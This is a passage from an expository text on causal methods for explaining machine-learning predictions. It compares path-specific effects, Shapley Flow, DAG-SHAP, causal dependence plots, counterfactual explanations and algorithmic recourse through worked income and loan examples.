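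In the income example, the model is f = E + 2R, where E is education and R is job role. Raising E from 0 to 1 has a direct effect of 1 on f and an indirect effect of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 through R, for a total of 2.2. Status (S) is not a model input, so its whole effect of 1.9 is indirect.

Path-specific effects, which Avin, Shpitser and Pearl analysed in 2005, divide the indirect effect further. Each arrow on the chosen route carries the value that follows from the new setting, and every other arrow carries the value that follows from the baseline. Let E(s) be the education a person would have with status s, and R(s, e) the job role she would have with status s and education e. The effect of moving status from 0 to 1 along one route is then the average of the expression in the middle column minus the average prediction at S = 0:

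| Route | Prediction to average, as f(education, job role) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| S → E → f | f(E(1), R(0, E(0))) | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| S → R → f | f(E(0), R(1, E(0))) | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 |
| S → E → R → f | f(E(0), R(0, E(1))) | 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.6 |

In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. The total effect is the sum of the effects along all the paths, which is 1.9 here.

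### What a single path leaves out

The most common simplification is to count only a feature's direct effect on the output, which gives status a score of 0. Marginal Shapley values and the average causal effect of Chattopadhyay and colleagues both do this.

An analyst can also follow only one mediated route. Someone who knows that family background affects education, but overlooks its influence on careers, would trace S → E → f and report 0.5, about a quarter of the total. This error is harder to notice than a score of zero because the causal analysis appears to have accounted for indirect effects.

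In the income example, both simplifications make the effect too small because every coefficient is positive. If the paths had effects of opposite sign, looking at only one could give the wrong sign for the total effect. Suppose education had a negative coefficient in the model, with f = −E + 2R. The effect along S → E → f would then be −0.5, although raising status would still raise the prediction by 0.9.

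### When the routes do not add up

The effects along each route can be added in the income model because education and job role contribute separately to the prediction. Suppose instead that f = E × R, and consider a person whose noise terms are 0.5 for education and 0 for job role. With S = 0, she has E = 0.5 and R = 0.3, so the prediction is 0.15. With S = 1, she has E = 1 and R = 1, so the prediction is 1.

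Changing education alone, with job role kept at 0.3, adds 0.15. Changing job role alone, with education kept at 0.5, adds 0.35. Changing both adds 0.85, which is 0.35 more than the sum of the separate effects. This extra amount is the product of the two increases (0.5 × 0.7), and it can't be attributed to either feature alone.

If the changes are made one after the other, their effects must sum to 0.85, but the split depends on the order. Education gets 0.15 and job role gets 0.70 if education changes first, whereas education gets 0.50 and job role gets 0.35 if job role changes first. Dividing the whole effect therefore requires a rule about order, and Shapley values provide one by averaging over the possible orders.

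The same difficulty affects direct and indirect effects. For f = S × R and the same person, moving status from 0 to 1 raises the prediction from 0 to 1. The direct effect is 0.3, because job role stays at 0.3 while the status entry becomes 1. The indirect effect is 0, because the status entry stays at 0 and multiplies everything away. Pearl's formula for the general case subtracts the indirect effect of the reverse change:

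Total effect (x* to x) = direct effect (x* to x) − indirect effect (x to x*)

Moving status back from 1 to 0, with the status entry kept at 1, lowers the prediction by 0.7. Subtracting this change from 0.3 gives 0.3 − (−0.7) = 1. In a linear model, the reverse indirect effect is the indirect effect with its sign changed, so the ordinary sum is correct.

### The recanting witness

Some path-specific effects cannot be determined even with the graph and unlimited data. The effect along S → E → f uses E(1) on the arrow from education to the prediction and E(0) on the arrow from education to job role. It therefore depends on how the education a person would have with high status relates to the education they would have with average status, and nobody can observe both for the same person.

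A variation on the example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that luck works in reverse for people of high status:

E = 0.5S + noise if S is below 0.5

E = 0.5S − noise otherwise

The noise is symmetric around zero, so education has the same distribution as before at every level of status. The data look the same, and so would the results of any experiment that set status, education or job role. But someone who would get more education than expected in an average family would now get less than expected in a privileged one.

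For f = E × R, the average effect of changing status from 0 to 1 along the path S → E → f is 0 under the original equations and −0.9 under the new ones. The total effect is 0.35 under both.

Avin and colleagues call education a recanting witness here, like a witness who changes their account. A variable is a recanting witness when a chosen route passes through it and an unchosen route also leads from it to the output. They proved that in a graph without hidden common causes, a recanting witness is the only thing that makes a path-specific effect unidentifiable.

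An analyst can avoid this problem by choosing routes that do not split at education, such as S → R → f alone or both routes through education together. She can also make assumptions beyond the graph. Equations with additive noise, like those in the income example, fix how E(0) and E(1) are related. For a linear prediction such as E + 2R, that relation does not matter because the averages of E(0) and E(1) are enough.

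### Connections among a network's inputs

Reddy and colleagues want a neural network to learn indirect effects during training. They add trainable connections among its inputs, following the arrows of a known causal graph. For example, if status causes education, a small regression or network predicts the education input from the status input.

Each pass through the training data has two phases:

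1. The connections among the inputs stay frozen. The rest of the network learns to predict the outcome from the recorded features.
2. Features without causes keep their recorded values, and the connections compute all the others from their direct causes. The whole network then trains on these computed values, with a penalty for each computed value that differs from the recorded one.

With pa(xᵢ) for the recorded or computed values of a feature's direct causes and gᵢ for the connection that predicts it, the loss in phase 2 is

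prediction loss + λ Σ (xᵢ − gᵢ(pa(xᵢ)))²

where the sum runs over all training cases and all features with causes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Phase 1 matters because the computed values contain no noise. In the income example, phase 2 alone would show the network education as 0.5S and job role as 0.7S, and it could not learn what either contributes separately.

Reddy and colleagues define direct and indirect effects much as Pearl does, with the feature's children (the features it directly causes) as the mediators. These mediators are enough to separate direct from indirect effects, because every indirect path from the feature to the output goes through a child. Reddy and colleagues also assume that the causal graph has no hidden confounders. If an unrecorded variable influenced both status and education, the causal effect estimated by the regression would wrongly include the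 association that variable created between them.

They describe the average total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The model f = S × R is a counterexample. For the person above, the direct and indirect effects sum to 0.3, but the total effect is 1. Averaged over the population, where job role has mean zero at S = 0, the direct and indirect effects are both 0, but the total is 0.7. A reader who saw only the direct and indirect effects would conclude that status has no effect. Their synthetic experiment could not have exposed the problem because the features contribute separately in its outcome equation.

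Their indirect effect also combines all mediated paths into one number, so status would get 1.9 instead of separate effects of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. Their written procedure for computing it updates only the children of the chosen feature and keeps all other features at their usual averages. In a pure chain, S → E → R → f, job role is a grandchild of status and would not change, so status would get an indirect effect of zero, contrary to the definition.

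The method conveniently accepts a partial graph, but it captures indirect effects only along the connections in that graph, so it can reproduce the second simplification exactly. For example, if the graph's only connection is from status to education, the method gives 0.5 as the effect of status on f = E + 2R.

The main experiments compare total effects with reference values from the adjustment formula. The table gives the root mean squared error, averaged over features:

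| Data | Average causal effect (2019) | CREDO | Causal Shapley values | Input connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Car fuel consumption | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Lung cancer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Proteins in cells | 0.71 | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The protein result is the most impressive. On lung cancer, the differences mean little because the new method's error had a spread of 0.33. Nobody knows the true graph for fuel consumption, so the researchers drew one and checked each arrow by asking GPT-3.5. The reference values depend on that same graph, so the test cannot reveal a mistake in it. Causal Shapley values are at a disadvantage throughout because they divide up a prediction rather than estimate an effect.

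An ablation on the synthetic data supports the central idea more directly. In these data, the feature W influences the outcome only through other features. Removing W's outgoing connections raised the error in its total effect from 0.04 to 0.08.

Only one comparison tests the indirect effects themselves, and it uses the synthetic data. The method's average error is slightly lower than that of causal Shapley values (1.67 against 1.72), but it does slightly worse on a second measure, which compares the shapes of the effect curves (2.86 against 2.80). For W, the error is 3.09 for the indirect effect but was 0.04 for the total effect, although the two effects are the same quantity. The two tests probably used different scales for the outcome, since the network's prediction error is 0.010, far below the noise in the unscaled outcome. Even so, the evidence that the method learns indirect effects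 well is weak.

The loss in accuracy was small. Classification accuracy stayed the same on lung cancer and fell by 0.1 points on proteins, while the prediction error for fuel consumption rose from 0.008 to 0.013.

### Plotting the total and the direct effect

One does not have to retrain a model to study its indirect effects. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, in *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023), leave the model as it is and place a separate causal model of the features in front of it. To plot how predictions depend on a feature, they set the feature to each value on a grid, use the causal model to work out the other features of every person in the data, and run the predictor on the results. Each person gets a curve, and the average of the curves is the main output. The intervention determines which effect the plot shows:

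- A total dependence plot lets all the feature's descendants change with it.
- A natural direct dependence plot resets the descendants to their recorded values.
- A natural indirect dependence plot changes the descendants but gives the predictor the feature's own recorded value.

The feature need not be an input to the predictor, as long as the causal model includes it. For status in the income example, the average direct curve would be flat, while the total and indirect curves would rise by 1.9 per unit. Loftus and colleagues suggest using such curves to test whether a model depends on a sensitive attribute that it does not receive.

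The natural direct dependence plot is provably identical to a partial dependence plot with its individual curves, because resetting every descendant amounts to changing one input and leaving the rest alone. A partial dependence plot therefore always shows a direct effect on the prediction, even when it is not a reliable guide to the real outcome.

Their leading example has parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary:

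F = 2P³ + noise

salary = F − P² + noise

Raising P from 0 to 1 directly lowers the average salary by 1 and raises it by 2 through school funding, for a total gain of 1. The direct effect alone would therefore give the wrong sign for the total. Loftus and colleagues also trained a random forest on data from these equations. The forest's curve for the direct effect rose, although the true curve falls, while its curve for the total effect was closer to the truth. Parental income and school funding are strongly related in the data, so a forest can predict salaries well while misjudging the effect of each.

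The signs also differ in real data on proteins in human cells, for which a published causal graph exists. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network to predict one protein, p44/42, and plotted its dependence on another, PKA. The total dependence plot rises, but the direct plot falls, and so do plots based on SHAP and on accumulated local effects, another standard method. All of these plots can be correct because they measure different things. A biologist planning to raise PKA in a living cell would need the total dependence plot, assuming the graph is right and the network has learned the real relations.

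The plots depend on the causal model. For data on breast tumours, Loftus and colleagues learned the graph with an algorithm, which did not determine the direction of the link between cell size and cell shape. They drew the plots for both directions and for no link. The total dependence of the diagnosis on cell shape changed noticeably between the three graphs. Showing the range of curves is a sensible way to report this uncertainty, although it covers only the graphs the analyst included.

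Another type of plot holds chosen features constant. In the income example, holding job role fixed isolates S → E → f, with a slope of 0.5, and holding education fixed isolates S → R → f, with a slope of 0.8. But no choice of fixed features isolates S → E → R → f, because fixing education or job role blocks it and leaving both free includes the other two routes. Subtracting the other two slopes from the total of 1.9 gives its slope, 0.6, but only because the model is linear. Isolating this route in general requires controlling the arrows separately.

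### Credit for arrows instead of features

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph. Its explanations compare a case with a background case, such as an average person. Switching on an arrow passes a new value of the cause to its effect. Until then, the effect still responds to the cause's background value.

The algorithm starts at a variable without causes and follows the arrows forwards, updating each variable it reaches. When it reaches the prediction, it credits the change in the prediction to the whole route it took. It then goes back to the last variable with an unused outgoing arrow and continues from there. The credit depends on which arrow it takes first at each variable, so the method averages over all these choices. An arrow's credit is the sum over the routes that contain it.

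For an applicant with S = E = R = 1, a background of zeros and f = E + 2R, the noise terms must also be part of the graph. Her noise is 0.5 for education and 0 for job role. The arrows then get these credits:

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| S → E | 1.1 |
| S → R | 0.8 |
| Noise → E | 1.1 |
| Noise → R | 0 |
| E → R | 1.2 |
| E → f | 1.0 |
| R → f | 2.0 |

The credit flowing into education (1.1 + 1.1) equals the credit flowing out (1.2 + 1.0), and the same holds for job role. Any line that separates the initial causes from the prediction cuts arrows whose credits add up to 3.

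Two of these lines reproduce the scores of methods that seemed to conflict. In the first, the arrows into the prediction carry 1 and 2, the marginal Shapley values of education and job role. In the second, the arrows out of status and the two noise terms carry 1.9, 1.1 and 0, the asymmetric Shapley values. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two methods explain different parts of one system. For marginal scores, the model is only the program, while for asymmetric scores it also includes the processes that produce the program's inputs.

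When features interact, averaging over orders distributes the part of the effect that separate routes miss. For f = E × R and the person whose status moves from 0 to 1 while her noise stays the same, the routes get:

| Route | Changed on its own | Shapley Flow |
|---|---|---|
| S → E → f | 0.15 | 0.325 |
| S → R → f | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| S → E → R → f | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Sum | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Wang and colleagues prove that their scores are the only ones that meet four requirements. The credits across any dividing line must sum to the change in the prediction, and an arrow that never changes anything must get zero. The credits for a weighted sum of models must be the same weighted sum of the models' credits. Finally, an arrow must get the same credit whichever dividing line one uses. This last requirement rules out some orders of updating and is why the algorithm finishes one branch before starting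 another.

The Shapley Flow paper checked the method on linear models, using a random graph and health data on 9,932 people. Shapley Flow made no error on a feature's direct effect or on the effect of changing the feature and letting the features that depend on it change too. The paper calls this second effect indirect, but in Pearl's terms it is the total effect. Marginal scores made no error on direct effects but were off by an average of 0.8 on total effects in the health data, and asymmetric scores had errors on both. The check tests the software more than the idea, because in a linear model the credits on the arrows equal the correct answers by algebra, and a method that gives each feature one score cannot match two different targets.

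In one example from the health data, a model predicts the risk of death for a 40-year-old woman, compared with a background age of 35. Her age scored 0.10 under marginal Shapley values and 0.16 under asymmetric ones, but −0.26 under conditional ones, as though being older protected her. The conditional score is negative because people with her magnesium level are on average older than 40, so if magnesium is added first, learning her age lowers the expected risk. Shapley Flow also separates age's direct contribution from its contribution through blood pressure. The researchers drew the graph themselves and call it an oversimplification, so this split is only an illustration.

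The method requires more than the graph. Partway through an update, the prediction may already respond to a person's new education while her job role still responds to the old one, which is the recanting-witness problem. Wang and colleagues can compute such a state because their graph has explicit noise terms and an equation for each variable, but a different set of equations that fit the data equally well could give different credits.

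### Setting arrows in causal order

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) also work with arrows in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, but they want one score per feature, and they want the scores to sum to the prediction minus its average. Shapley Flow does not provide such scores. Adding up the credit on a feature's outgoing arrows gives that feature's total effect, and the three total effects sum to 6.1 for a prediction of 3.

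Their method, DAG-SHAP, intervenes on an arrow by fixing the value it carries. Fixing S → E at 1 makes education respond as if status were 1, while job role still responds to status as it normally varies. The method fixes all the arrows one at a time, in every order in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. An arrow's score is its average contribution:

Ψ(a) = (1/|Π|) Σ_{π ∈ Π} [ v(arrows up to and including a) − v(arrows before a) ]

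Here Π is the set of permitted orders, and v is the expected prediction when the listed arrows carry the person's actual values. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing arrows.

For f = E + 2R and S = E = R = 1, the arrow S → E contributes 1.1 and S → R contributes 0.8. The arrows E → R and E → f contribute 0.6 and 0.5, because they carry only the effect of raising education from the 0.5 that her status predicts to her actual 1. The arrow R → f contributes nothing, because her job role is what her background and education predict. The feature scores for S, E and R are 1.9, 1.1 and 0, which equal the asymmetric Shapley values. In a linear model with this kind of graph, intervening on arrows does not change the feature scores.

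Asymmetric scores and DAG-SHAP differ when features interact. Sun and colleagues object that asymmetric scores never give a cause any credit for its interactions with its effects, because the cause is always added first. DAG-SHAP can add a feature's direct arrow to the prediction late, even though it must add the feature's arrows to other features early.

DAG-SHAP reduces the instability but does not remove it, as the earlier model that compares two coin flips shows. Adding an arrow of zero strength between the flips changed their asymmetric scores from 1/4 each to 0 and 1/2. With the same arrow, DAG-SHAP gives 1/6 and 1/3, because the first flip's direct arrow comes after the second's in only one of the three permitted orders.

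The paper's numerical example is less convincing. In it, X₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, X₂ is X₁ plus noise that is also uniform between 0 and 1, and the output is the larger of X₁ and X₂. For X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, Sun and colleagues report DAG-SHAP scores of 3/2 for X₁ and 1/2 for X₂, compared with causal Shapley values of 3/4 and 5/4. They take the reversed ranking as a sign that only their method correctly ranks X₁ as the more important feature.

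But the calculation mixes two baselines. It starts from an output of 0, as if both features were 0, and then uses the noise's average of 1/2 once X₁ is set. If the calculation starts from the average output, which is 1, DAG-SHAP gives 1/2 to each feature, while causal Shapley values give 1/4 to X₁ and 3/4 to the other feature. Intervening on arrows still gives X₁, the cause, more credit than causal Shapley values do, but not more than the other feature gets.

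Sun and colleagues also say that Shapley Flow cannot credit a feature in the middle of the graph for its own variation. That is true when the graph has no noise terms, but Wang and colleagues added one to each variable in their health graph. Adding noise terms in the income example gives education's own variation a credit of 1.1, the same as DAG-SHAP.

A clearer advantage of DAG-SHAP is that, with a correct graph and no hidden confounders, it requires only the ordinary distribution of each feature given its direct causes. When an arrow out of education carries a fixed value, that value is the person's recorded education, and the permitted orders ensure that S → E is already set by then. The calculation never combines E(0) with E(1), so it avoids the recanting witness. The two versions of the education equation, with and without reversed luck, would give the same DAG-SHAP scores.

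In the experiments, the method had the smallest error on every data set. The table gives the mean absolute error for neural networks:

| Data | DAG-SHAP | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 6.84 | 19.80 | 31.02 | 58.75 | 78.92 |
| Census income | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Wages of young men | 0.08 | 0.27 | 2.44 | 0.52 | 1.76 |

These errors are distances from a benchmark. To build it, the researchers split each cause into copies, one for each outgoing arrow, then computed asymmetric causal Shapley values for the copies and added them up. Scoring a copy with a single arrow is nearly the same as scoring the arrow, so the benchmark already relies on the idea being tested. The results show that DAG-SHAP computes the quantity its designers intended and that the other methods compute a different one.

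Sun and colleagues left Shapley Flow, the most relevant competing method, out of the comparison on the grounds that every feature in their data has variation of its own. They could have included it by adding noise terms to the graph.

The number of permitted orders grows quickly with the number of arrows, so the method samples them. In a test with 100 features and 200 arrows, 128 sampled orders took 57.5 seconds per case on 128 parallel threads. The published algorithm shuffles all the arrows at random and discards any order that breaks the rule. In the income example, 11 of the 120 possible orders are permitted. In the graph with 200 arrows, fewer than one in 10²³ would be, so an implementation for large graphs should generate permitted orders directly.

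## Counterfactual explanations with and without a causal model

An applicant rejected by a bank may want to know whether it would have accepted her if she had studied longer or grown up in another family, rather than how the prediction divides among her features. She cannot learn this from population averages, because she differs from the average person in ways that would have stayed the same under those changes.

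### Inferring the noise, changing the feature, recomputing the rest

A structural causal model answers such a question in three steps:

1. Infer the person's noise terms from her observed features.
2. Set the chosen feature to its new value, overriding its usual equation.
3. Recompute the features downstream and the prediction, using the noise from step 1.

In the income example, E = 0.5S + noise, R = 0.4S + 0.6E + noise and f = E + 2R. Take the applicant with S = E = R = 1. Her status predicts an education of 0.5, so her education noise is 0.5. Her status and education together predict a job role of 1, so her job-role noise is 0. With status set to 0, her education becomes 0.5 and her job role 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The prediction falls from 3 to 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1.

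| Change | Education | Job role | Prediction | Prediction if no other feature responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Status set to 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Education set to 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Job role set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is what a method would give if it treated the features as independent: her status then makes no difference.

The first step makes the answer specific to her. Setting everyone's status to 0 would make the average prediction 0, but hers would be 1.1, because she would still have more education than her background predicts.

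That step also needs more than a causal graph. The previous section's variant with reversed luck has the same graph and fits the same data, but under it her education of 1 implies a noise of −0.5. With average status, she would then have had an education of −0.5, a job role of −0.3 and a prediction of −1.1 instead of 1.1.

### The smallest change that flips a decision

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explanations that need no causal model. In a typical one, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have lent to her at £45,000. The proposal came out of a debate over European data protection law, and part of its appeal is that a company can give such explanations without revealing how its model works.

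Their definition lets some variables change while all the others stay constant. Finding a good explanation is then a search for the input x′ closest to the person's actual input x that gives a desired output y′:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving far from x. In practice, one solves for x′, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. Starting from several random points gives several answers. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering these together, since the nearest one may involve something the person cannot change.

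The distance d adds up the changes in all features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of a value from the median). A sum of absolute changes favours answers that alter few features. The choice of distance greatly affected the results of an experiment on law students, in which a small neural network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. The search looked for changes that would give each student an average predicted score. With ordinary squared distance, it returned fractional and negative values for race. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the recommended distance, the grade average stayed fixed, and a typical answer was "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score".

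For both black students among the five examples, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. The income model is an extreme example. Suppose a bank lends when the prediction is at least 4, so our applicant falls short by 1. Education and job role have the same spread, but a one-unit increase in job role raises the prediction twice as much, so the nearest successful input has a job role of 1.5 and everything else unchanged. A search of this kind can never change status, because status is not an input.

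### The case for ignoring the causal model

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge making "naive assumptions that variables are independent of one another", and they offer two reasons. The first concerns errors in the data. If a bank has entered the wrong job role, correcting it doesn't change the entry for education, so changing one input at a time is the right test. This is a good argument, and it requires the independent-features assumption only for model inputs.

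The second reason is practical. Their other experiment predicted diabetes from eight measurements, and an explanation might tell a patient that her risk score would be 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3. It would be very hard to build an accurate model of how pregnancies, age and body mass index affect one another, and then explain it to a patient. They add that the model may be irrelevant to her, although it might help a doctor choose a treatment.

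Whether it is irrelevant depends on why she wants the explanation. Wachter and colleagues list three purposes: understanding a decision, contesting it, and learning what to change to get a better one. Their defence works well for the first two but is much weaker for the third, because a person who acts on advice changes a real-world feature, and other features may change with it. They partly concede this when they suggest calculating changes in income and career together, so that the explanation describes a realistic situation.

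### Recourse as an intervention

Recourse is what a person can do to obtain a different decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, recast the search for it as a search for the best intervention. For the bank above, the problem is to choose a set of features A and new values a that

minimise cost(A = a), subject to f(x after A = a) ≥ 4

Here "x after A = a" is the person's three-step counterfactual. The cost includes only the changes she makes herself, not the changes that follow from them.

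This can reverse the advice. Suppose that moving any feature by one standard deviation takes one unit of effort. Raising her job role by 0.5 raises the prediction by 1, as before. But each unit of education now raises the prediction by 2.2, since job role rises too, so she needs to raise education by only 0.45, which takes less effort. She ends with an education of 1.45 and a job role of 1.27. Under Wachter and colleagues' distance measure, this is further from her present position than raising job role alone to 1.5, because the measure also counts the rise in job role that education causes.

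Ignoring the other features can also produce advice that fails. Suppose time spent studying reduced people's seniority, with a coefficient of −0.6 instead of 0.6. The nearest input that changes only education would still have E = 2, but following that advice would lower the prediction by 0.2.

But nobody knows the equations exactly. The applicant from a poor family has S = −1 and E = R = 1, and her job role is 0.8 higher than her status and education predict. Under the usual equations, raising her education to 1.45 brings her prediction to 4. If the effect of career luck reversed once education passed 1.2, the data and the results of any experiment would look the same, but her advantage of 0.8 would become a disadvantage, and the same increase in education would lower her prediction to 0.8.

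Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic Recourse under Imperfect Causal Knowledge* (2020) that without the true structural equations, nobody can guarantee that a recommended action will work. They proposed two ways to choose actions that are likely to work. One assumes additive normal noise and averages over the equations that fit the data. The other needs only the causal graph and estimates how the action would turn out for people who resemble the applicant in the features the action cannot affect. In their experiments, both gave more reliable recommendations than methods that treated a single estimated model as correct.

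The second approach is far more cautious in the income example. If education were set to 1.45 for people with S = −1, only about 5% of them would reach a prediction of 4. Education would have to rise to 2.18 for their average prediction to reach 4. Raising job role to 1.5 works under either set of equations, because no other feature responds to it. An adviser who trusts the equations would recommend education, while one who trusts only the graph would recommend the job, as Wachter and colleagues' search does.

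### Two sufficient causes hide each other

Even with a perfect causal model, changing one feature at a time can miss causes. Suppose a second bank lends to anyone whose education or job role is at least 1. The applicant with S = E = R = 1 meets both conditions. Changing either feature alone doesn't change the decision, so both score zero, even though they are the only reason she got the loan. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that it leads researchers who intervene on neural networks to miss some causes.

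Carrying a change through the causal graph helps only in some cases. With the original arrows, setting her education to 0 lowers her job role to 0.4, so the bank refuses her and education no longer scores zero, but job role still does. If only shared causes linked the two features, both would score zero.

Shapley values avoid these zeros, but they split the credit between features, so two equal shares don't show whether either feature alone was enough for the outcome or both were needed.

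### Dependence that does not carry along a chain

A second problem is that counterfactual dependence can hold at each link in a chain of causes but not from the first event to the last. Mueller retells a story by the philosopher Ned Hall in which a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. He would not have ducked without the boulder, and he would have died if he had not ducked. But he did not survive because of the boulder, since he would have lived without it.

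The same thing happens in the income example if the model is f = 2R − 2.8E. The prediction depends on job role, and job role depends on status. But setting the applicant's status to 0 leaves her prediction at −0.8, because the resulting change in job role lowers it by as much as the change in education raises it. An explanation that joined two correct statements, that her background got her the job and that the job raised her prediction, would wrongly imply that her background raised her prediction.

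Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A. Each possible value of B must result from some value of A, and B must lie on every causal path from A to C. Job role fails the second condition because status also affects the prediction through education. Mueller expects single neurons to fail it almost always, since signals from one layer reach a later one through many neurons at once. Researchers should therefore compute the effect of a distant cause directly rather than infer it from the individual links.

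### Attribution to sets of features

One remedy for overdetermination is to change features together. In *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021) look for but-for causes, defined as the smallest sets of features that can flip a decision when changed together. At the second bank, education and job role form one such set. A model can have exponentially many of these sets, so Biradar and colleagues give three ways to condense them into a score per feature.

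A third hypothetical bank shows how the scores differ. It lends to anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both a steady job and savings. An applicant who has all three would be refused only without the guarantor and either the job or the savings, so there are two but-for causes, the guarantor together with the job and the guarantor together with the savings.

| Score | How it treats the causes a feature belongs to | Guarantor | Job | Savings |
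|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1 divided by the size of the smallest | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Holler–Packel | Their number, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Deegan–Packel | The sum of 1/size, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

With three features, 2ⁿ⁻¹ is 4. Unlike the other two scores, the responsibility score does not reflect that the guarantor belongs to both causes. Biradar and colleagues prove that each score is the only one that meets its own list of requirements, so choosing a score means choosing which list of requirements to accept.

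Their method also assumes that no feature causes another. They acknowledge that this assumption makes the method somewhat less general, but it simplifies the effect of an intervention, and the real causal relations are usually unknown.

Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, ask the opposite question: which sets of features are enough to produce the output? Their score compares how probable the actual output y is when somebody fixes the features in a set C at their actual values with how probable it is when nobody fixes anything:

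score(C) = 1 − log P(y | do(C)) / log P(y)

A score of 1 means that C guarantees the output, and a negative score means that fixing C makes the output less likely. Their example is a cloud service that fails (Y = 1) only if two components both fail. The components fail independently, the first 10% of the time and the second 80%.

| First component | Second component | Service | Score of first | Score of second | Score of both |
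|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Works | Fails | Works | 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Fails | Works | Works | −18.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The first row is a case of overdetermination, since either failure alone was enough. Each component therefore gets the full score here, whereas changing one component at a time would give both a score of zero. In the last row, the first component's rare failure gets most of the credit. It could not have brought the service down by itself, so its score of 0.9 reflects how common the other failure is.

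ICECREAM goes through the sets in order of size and returns the smallest ones that reach a chosen threshold. These sets also narrow the search for recourse, because changing the output requires changing something in every set that guarantees it. In the first row, each component is such a set, so the service goes down only if both fail.

Oesterle and colleagues tested ICECREAM on a random forest that rated 1,000 German loan applications as high or low risk. For one application rated high-risk, the prediction hardly changed when they fixed age group, housing and job status and randomised the other 18 features. When they instead fixed the features with the highest SHAP values, they could randomise only 16 before the prediction changed. Across all the applications for which they found a small set of features, the two approaches kept predictions about equally stable. ICECREAM also gives the number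 of features needed, which a ranking does not.

The advantage was larger in a simulated cloud system of ten services, where a service could fail on its own or because enough of the services feeding into it had failed. With more than two underlying errors, ICECREAM still found the right combination almost every time, while the accuracy of the competing methods dropped sharply. Those methods scored each service separately and then applied a cut-off, which works poorly for the joint failures that made up the simulation.

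For the loan model, Oesterle and colleagues follow Janzing and colleagues and assume that the inputs have no causal links to one another. Their method can use a causal graph where one exists, as it did for the cloud system. It does not work for continuous outputs such as a predicted income, and the number of sets to check grows exponentially if no small set is sufficient.

### Which of two causes was active

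Considering sets of features does not settle every dispute about which feature explains a decision. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects all women outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. Most people would say that the bank refused her because she is a woman, since it never looked at her credit. But changing only her gender would not have changed the outcome, because the bank would then have checked her credit and refused her anyway. Changing only her credit would not have changed it either, because the bank would still have rejected her as a woman.

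The bank lends only to men with good credit. Another bank could check everybody's credit first and then reject any women who passed. It would make the same decision for every combination of gender and credit, but it would have rejected Alice because of her credit. No method that looks only at inputs and outputs can distinguish the two banks. For either bank, Wachter and colleagues' search would change both features, and ICECREAM would give each feature a score of 1.

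Halpern's definition of an actual cause uses the steps in between. Some features with their actual values are an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The features had those values, and the outcome occurred.
- Other values of these features would have changed the outcome, with some set of other variables (the witness) held at their actual values.
- No smaller group of the features meets the first two conditions.

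For Alice, the witness is the fact that she did not fail a credit check. If we hold that fixed and change her gender, the bank lends to her. Changing her credit does not get her the loan under any witness, so only her gender is an actual cause. Finding this cause requires holding a downstream feature fixed, which was the mistake in the income example, much as a path-specific effect isolates one route.

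Checking the definition means searching through all possible witnesses, and their number doubles with each added variable. The definition also gives only a yes or a no. Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with an average, which they call probabilistic causal impact. For a feature of interest, the calculation repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw values for the noise.
2. Draw a set of candidate causes that includes the feature, and a set of witnesses.
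3. Run the causal model with the candidates at their actual values and the witnesses held fixed.
4. Run it again with the same noise and witnesses, but with other values for the candidates.
5. Count a success if the actual outcome occurs in the first run and not in the second.

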